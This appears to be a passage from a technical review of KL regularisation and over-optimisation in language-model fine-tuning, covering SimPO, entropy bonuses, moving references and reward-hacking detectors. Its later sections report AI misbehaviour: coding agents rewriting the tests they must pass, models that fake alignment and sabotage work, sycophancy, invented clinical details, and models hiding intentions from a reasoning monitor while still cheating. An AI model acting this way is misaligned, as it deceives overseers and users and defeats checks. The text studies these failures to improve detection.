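DPO also lost accuracy, so the missing reference model cannot fully explain the drop. Rashidinejad and Tian likewise report that GSM8K scores can fall substantially after either method. The two losses with a supervised term preserved mathematics accuracy much better. Adding such a term to SimPO in a later Llama 3 experiment raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

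After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users reported that the models had become worse at other tasks. The team then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates. (The mathematics scores use a different prompt format from the previous table.)

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO at 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
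| SimPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO at 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ lowered the mathematics score by about 20 points, while the chat benchmark score improved. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained at 10⁻⁶ scored 87.4% in mathematics, the same as before training, and lost about one point in general knowledge. A learning rate that preserves one model's abilities may therefore degrade another's.

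The evidence for the other two methods, CPO and ORPO, concerns quality more than distance. When bilingual judges rated English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6, CPO raised the average from 4.86 to 5.16. The human ratings matter because the automatic metrics in the CPO paper's main results had also helped select the training data. Hong and colleagues found that ORPO's responses to the same prompt were more alike than those of models trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

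### An entropy bonus in online training

If SimPO is at its core maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the same objective might also work online, where the policy generates new responses throughout training. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. They used the RLOO algorithm, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

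They compared two rewards, where r is the reward model's score:

- *KL penalty:* r(y) − β log[policy(y)/reference(y)], with β = 0.05
- *Entropy bonus:* r(y) − (β/|y|) log policy(y), with six values of β from 0.01 to 0.5

The entropy bonus was divided by length because a policy could otherwise increase the bonus just by writing more. The KL-penalised runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

| | KL penalty | Entropy bonus at 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus at 10⁻⁷ |
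|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Over-optimised | Stable |
| 2.8B | Stable | Over-optimised | Over-optimised |
| 6.9B | Stable | Over-optimised | Stable |

At 2.8 billion parameters, every entropy coefficient led to over-optimisation, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and no trained model beat the one it started from. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but about as much without an entropy bonus. The low learning rate kept it stable. Entropy fell in the stable runs and rose in the over-optimised ones.

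The two rewards change differently when a policy drifts. Suppose a policy moves from responses whose tokens typically have probability 0.5 under both models to responses whose tokens typically have probability 0.1 under the policy and 0.01 under the reference model. The KL penalty rises from zero to 2.3β for every token. The entropy bonus also rises, from 0.69β to 2.3β per response, so it rewards the policy for drifting.

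To find the source of the instability, Çağatan and Akgün measured the KL between successive versions of the policy. It stayed bounded in KL-penalised runs, including some with a weaker penalty that eventually over-optimised. It kept growing in runs with the entropy bonus, even those that looked healthy early on, and despite much lower learning rates. Total KL from the starting model was less informative, since the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised at KL values similar to those that the other two sizes tolerated.

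They then tried to stop the growth without a penalty by tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The KL between updates still increased, and the model still over-optimised.

In a final test, they reversed the sign of the entropy term, which rewards the policy for being more predictable. For the 1-billion-parameter model at 10⁻⁶, where the entropy bonus had always failed, coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 gave stable training, and 0.05 produced a win rate competitive with the KL penalty's. A coefficient of 0.01 restrained the policy too little, and 0.2 or more stalled learning. At 2.8 billion parameters, no coefficient worked. Low values stopped the reward from improving, and values of 0.1 or more eventually led to over-optimisation. The entropy bonus therefore seems to contribute to the failure at the smallest size, but reversing it is not a general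 remedy.

These experiments cover one task and one family of models, with an AI judge and a single run per configuration. Çağatan and Akgün also tried a second dataset, but could not get even DPO to work reliably on it. The failure at 10⁻⁶ is convincing because it occurred at all three sizes. Only the middle size failed at 10⁻⁷, an odd result that could be chance variation between runs.

The comparison also changes the weight on the log-probability, not only the reference. Because the entropy term is divided by length, even its largest coefficient gives the log-probability less weight than the KL penalty does for any summary of more than ten tokens. A weak KL penalty might have failed too, although the bounded updates in the runs with weaker penalties suggest it would have failed differently.

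### Whether stored data provide enough restraint

SimPO's good results and the failures online allow two interpretations. According to the more favourable one, a fixed dataset and a margin do most of what a reference model would do. DPO's loss can be rewritten as

−log sigmoid( β log policy(chosen) − β log policy(rejected) − m ), where m = β log[reference(chosen)/reference(rejected)].

The reference model thus contributes only a separate margin m for each pair. When Çağatan and Akgün trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, the batch averages of the log-ratio inside m stayed within a fairly narrow range, so SimPO's constant γ might be an adequate replacement for m. Meng and colleagues found that adding a fixed margin to DPO brought no consistent benefit, as one would expect if DPO already has a margin.

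This argument explains why removing the reference from DPO does so little harm. But neither loss limits the probability of unseen responses, so the argument does not show that either one keeps the policy close to its starting point.

A less favourable interpretation is that the restraint is a by-product of training settings that happened to suit the model. Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model offline with SimPO. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is known to work for DPO, the model over-optimised at every margin from 0 to 2, and larger margins made the problem worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO worked well. The contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 follows the same pattern, so the restraint can disappear even when the data stay fixed.

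The second interpretation fits the evidence better, but the online experiments give it less support than they seem to. They used a reward model and an explicit entropy bonus in place of SimPO's loss on pairs, so they show that the shared objective is unsafe online, but not that SimPO's own loss would fail there. Having a reference model doesn't guarantee stability either. When Liu and colleagues tested DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, it worked best at β = 0.02, and the model degenerated at β = 0.005.

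### Measuring distance outside the loss

Developers who train without a reference model can still use the starting model for evaluation. The most direct check is to sample responses from the current policy and sum the exact token-level KL along each one, which estimates the reverse KL over whole responses. The prompts should include subjects that the preference data do not cover. The largest values for single prompts are worth inspecting separately. If a change affects 1% of prompts, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt.

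Developers can estimate the forward KL using samples from the starting model, which helps them detect once-common responses that the policy now almost never produces. A KL estimate cannot show that a change is harmful, so developers also need to test abilities outside the preference data, such as mathematics, at several checkpoints and learning rates.

The training log should record the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, to reveal likelihood displacement. Çağatan and Akgün found that likelihoods fell extremely far in the over-optimised SimPO runs. In online training, the KL between successive policies is also worth recording, because its growth distinguished the entropy-bonus runs from the KL-penalised ones. Each model needs its own safe value for the total KL, found by comparing the KL with an independent measure of quality, because the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia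 model failed at distances that were harmless for both a smaller and a larger model.

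## Drift and reward hacking that the recorded divergence did not show

A training log usually shows the average reward, the loss, the response length and an estimate of the KL from the reference model. The policy can drift while the log shows the same rising reward and flat KL as a healthy run. This can happen because the policy changes on only a few prompts, because the code averages the KL over tokens while responses grow longer, because the reference model has also changed, or because the code contains an error.

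### Three standards of evidence

Cases of hidden drift differ in how much they prove about the surrogate:

- *A gap that caused harm:* an experiment shows that the surrogate differs from the intended divergence, and that harm follows from the difference. The glucose simulation meets this standard, because a penalty on occupancy measures prevented much of the harm that penalties on actions allowed. So do the VeXact experiments, where changing only the sampler prevented a collapse.
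- *A gap without measured harm:* the surrogate differs from the intended divergence, but no measurement shows that the model got worse as a result. PPO's probability ratios regularly passed their limit in robot simulations, for example, and the reward did not suffer.
- *Harm at an ordinary KL:* the policy gets worse while the recorded KL stays in a range that developers would accept. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model collapsed at KL values that two other sizes tolerated.

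Harm at an ordinary KL is not enough to show that the surrogate is at fault, because true reward can fall even under an exact KL limit, as the curves of Gao and colleagues illustrate.

The gap caused harm when training with k3 in the reward collapsed, but any developer would notice a failed run. Reward hacking is harder to notice because the reward, the number developers watch most closely, improves.

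### An error in a KL correction

A bug in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, is an example of a gap without measured harm. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes the bug, which affected how the library's version of GRPO corrected its KL estimate for responses from an older policy. The code should have weighted each token's estimate by that token's probability ratio, but a one-line mistake made it use the response's average ratio instead.

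Suppose a response has two tokens with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 and KL estimates of 0 and 0.4. The correct total is 0.6, but the faulty code gives 0.4. In the affected runs, the loss fell normally and evaluation scores seemed to improve. A contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published specification.

The usual training curves may have been unable to reveal the error, and Bajaj concludes that no measurement during training could have. But developers can test such code before training, on a problem small enough to solve exactly. Shah and colleagues tested KL gradient estimates this way, using simple models of binary sequences for which a formula gives the true gradient. They compared the true gradient with estimates from 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. Estimates from k1 in the reward had little bias, while those from the other combinations had a large bias.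 A similar test with samples from an older policy would probably have exposed the TRL bug.

### References that move

Some methods replace the reference model during training. ProRL, a 2025 recipe from NVIDIA for long reinforcement-learning runs, periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy. Its developers found that without these resets, the KL term comes to dominate the loss, which shrinks updates and slows learning.

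Each reset returns the recorded KL to zero. In the earlier example, the reference model gives the only rewarded response with probability 0.001, the reward is 1 and β is 0.2. The table shows what happens if we train to the exact optimum, reset the reference and train again.

| Round | Probability of rewarded response | Recorded KL (nats) | KL from original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
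| 2 | 95.7% | 1.78 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 99.97% | 0.04 | 6.9 |

The recorded KL is lowest at the end of the third round, when the policy is furthest from the original model.

Zhang and Ba use a running average instead of resets. After every step, the reference's parameters become η times their old values plus (1 − η) times the policy's. With η = 0.99, the reference's parameters move 1% of the way toward the policy's at each step.

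Suppose the reward keeps pushing the policy's parameters in one direction. The gap between the policy and the reference grows until both move at the same speed, then stays at a constant size d, with each moving d/100 per step. After 1,000 steps, the policy is about 10d from where it began. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance, so the KL from the original model is about 100 times the recorded value. A steady recorded KL of 0.01 nats would then correspond to about 1 nat from the original model. If the updates pointed in random directions and the penalty exerted no pull, the ratio would be about 20.

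Zhang and Ba also derive a stability condition for the gap between the policy and its running average. Assuming that the gradient and the curvature of the KL change slowly, the gap stays bounded if the product of the learning rate, β and the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix is less than 1 + η. This condition doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the original model. In the example, the policy continues to move away even though the gap is stable.

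On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.9% with both the running average and the top-k KL estimate, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. The running average also made it more likely that at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem was correct, which is some evidence against a loss of variety. These scores don't measure the distance from the original model or the effect on unrelated abilities, so moving references remain a gap, though no harm from them has been measured.

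Whether the gap matters depends on the purpose of the penalty. If the reward comes from an automatic check and the original model is weak at the task, there may be little reason to stay near that model. In RLHF, the penalty is supposed to keep responses in the range where the reward model is accurate, and that range does not move with the reference. Zhang and Ba name two earlier methods, TR-DPO and WARP, that used running averages in RLHF. Developers who use a running average as the reference can save a copy of the original model and measure the KL from it at each checkpoint.

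### Reasoning training without a KL term

The DAPO recipe for training reasoning models has no KL penalty. Its developers argue that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its initial distribution. Two other arguments for removing the penalty are that unfamiliar text from the policy makes a learned reward model inaccurate but does not affect an automatic check of the final answer in the same way, and that training without a reference model saves memory.

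Experiments by Shah and colleagues partly support this choice, because weaker penalties gave higher accuracy on mathematics. But training without a penalty was unstable in their runs with out-of-date responses, which counts against the choice.

An automatic check can also be exploited. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a check of the final answer gives the same reward to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. They also describe coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. A model can do either without moving far from the original, so the absence of a divergence penalty may not be the cause.

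*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, predicted how much earlier ability the models lost. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning had diverged less from the originals and forgotten less.

This finding is compatible with DAPO's argument. A policy may have to move some distance to learn a task, but two equally accurate policies can move different distances, and the one that moves further tends to forget more. The KL is therefore worth recording even when the loss does not penalise it. Developers who drop the penalty often stop loading the reference model too, so their logs contain no KL.

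### Production incidents

No public account of a production incident appears to record which divergence the developers tracked, so these incidents are not yet evidence that a surrogate failed, however serious the harm was.

Bajaj collected 50 incidents, 36 of them verifiable from public sources, and classed 53% of those 36 as silent, meaning that no monitoring flagged them. In the best-known examples, a lawyer filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a refund that the airline did not offer. Nobody had checked either output against a reliable record, and neither incident had anything to do with a policy's distance from its reference.

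The closest case is an experiment in a production training environment. According to a survey by Wang and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to cheat in coding environments later showed broader misbehaviour, including pretending to be aligned and sabotaging work. This links reward hacking to other harm, but the survey gives no KL to compare it with.

### The price of sycophancy in nats

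The same survey claims, without a citation, that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone "with a minimal footprint on the global KL penalty". The previous sentence in the survey cites Gao and colleagues and the later study of over-optimisation in methods such as DPO as evidence that severe over-optimisation occurs "even under strict KL constraints". Neither study isolates sycophancy. Elsewhere, the survey cites both studies for harm at high KL, which is closer to what they measured.

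The claim is still correct about what a KL limit permits. If the reference model gives sycophantic responses 10% of the time, a policy can give them 50% of the time at a KL of 0.51 nats and 100% of the time at 2.3 nats.

Training may or may not find such a low-KL route. Dandapanthula and colleagues provide two relevant experiments. In one, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had expressed a wrong belief, and could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. They calculated the exact optimum under a judge that rewarded agreement, without a training run, and found that the share of wrong answers rose from 3.1% to 37.7%. By the two-outcome formula, such a change requires an average KL of at least 0.67 nats.

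The other experiment did train a policy, a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to write clinical notes. An automated judge scored the notes for completeness, using instructions that another model had revised after seeing eight labelled notes from the original model. After 128 updates, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs had risen from 1.6% to 19.8%. A stronger model's rating of the notes fell from 0.651 to 0.563, while the original judge's completeness score rose.

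The increase in invented vital signs requires a KL divergence of at least 0.33 nats. The trained policy's actual divergence may be much larger, since its style, vocabulary and length could also have changed. These results support the view that harmful changes can require only a small KL divergence, but they do not show that trained policies make those changes with the minimum divergence.

### How well the detectors work

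A useful detector has to catch harmful changes without raising too many false alarms. The published evidence for most of the proposed checks shows that they found something in particular runs, but only a few come with figures that developers could use to estimate error rates.

A stronger reward model held out of training can reveal gains that exist only in the proxy, as the two larger models did in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. Small declines are harder to detect. In that experiment, the fall in quality under a weak penalty was smaller than some drops in other runs, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch it would also have gone off in those runs. The check also fails if both reward models overrate the same responses.

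Expert labels avoid that problem only if they cover the responses that training will favour. In the trivia experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers, and the optimised model was still wrong more than 33% of the time. When the 256 labels were instead on answers drawn to cover those an optimised model might favour, the error rate was 2.1%. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 draws with their method and more than 14,000 from the original model.

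Separate KL values for medical, legal or coding prompts can reveal a change that the overall average hides, but small groups give noisy estimates. The film-review experiment of Amini and colleagues implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats for a single response's k1. The average over a group of 20 prompts with one response each would then have a standard deviation of 0.8 nats. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 100 groups and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of checks on an unchanged policy will raise at least one. Sampling more responses per prompt and repeating the test on fresh samples would reduce both problems.

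The largest per-token values can expose a mismatch that the average hides, as they did between the sampling and training engines. But the maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens sampled. If one token in a million exceeds a threshold in a healthy run, a batch of 512 responses with 4,000 tokens each has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Developers therefore need to set the threshold from healthy runs with similar batch sizes and response lengths, or count how many tokens exceed it.

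In the Pythia experiments, growth in the KL between successive policies distinguished the runs with an entropy bonus but did not reveal the over-optimisation in some runs with a weak KL penalty.

*Signals inside the reward model.* Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual responses in the reward model's internal representations. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector s of 128 or 256 numbers. Its training preserves information that predicts people's preferences and discards as much of the rest as possible. Detection has three steps:

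1. Compute the vectors for responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, and find their mean m and covariance matrix C.
2. For each new response, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance (s − m)ᵀC⁻¹(s − m). This counts a deviation as large if the original responses vary little in that direction.
3. Flag the response if a normal distribution would produce such a distance less than 1% of the time.

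The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of flagged responses. When the model was trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Across the four language models and 15 datasets that Miao and colleagues examined, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked consistently lay far from the original ones. The method depends on InfoRM's compression, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representations did not reliably correspond to hacking.

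The main evidence is a set of plots that show a clear separation but don't give detection or false-alarm rates. The test should in theory flag 1% of ordinary responses, but the actual rate may be higher because the method first removes extreme examples from the original responses to make their distribution closer to normal. The remaining responses look less varied, so ordinary responses outside their range count as outliers.

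GPT-4's labels also covered only repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant text. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about sycophancy or invented facts, which can appear in fluent and relevant responses. Rare failures of any kind are hard to detect. With 1,000 responses and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flags about 10 ordinary responses, give or take 3, so two hacked responses would not noticeably change the count.

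On two datasets, stopping a Llama 2 run when MOP rose gave better results than training to the end or using a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues also subtract the Mahalanobis distance from the reward in place of the KL penalty. With Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred responses from the model trained this way on 57% of helpfulness prompts and those from the model trained with the KL penalty on 13%. On harmlessness prompts, where reward hacking was more common, the difference was only 30% to 24%. The Mahalanobis penalty is another surrogate, because a small divergence between the compressed vectors does not limit the divergence between full responses.

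*IR³* (2026) measures more directly how accurately hacking can be detected. The method infers the reward that a trained model seems to follow, isolates the part associated with hacking, and scores each response by the size of that part. Its AUROC, the probability that a hacked response scores higher than an ordinary one, was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the proxy reward and simple rules.

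Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 raises many false alarms when hacking is rare. If the scores of hacked and ordinary responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary responses catches about 57% of hacked ones. When 1% of responses are hacked, about nine in ten alarms are false. Such a detector is adequate for choosing which responses people should read, but not for rejecting responses automatically.

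Training against a detector can also make it less reliable. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read coding agents' reasoning detected reward hacking better than one that saw only their actions. When training penalised what the monitor found, the models learned to keep their intentions out of their reasoning and continued to cheat. The same could happen with a penalty on InfoRM's distances. Using a detector only to choose a stopping point puts much less optimisation pressure on it, because the policy receives no gradient from the detector's score.
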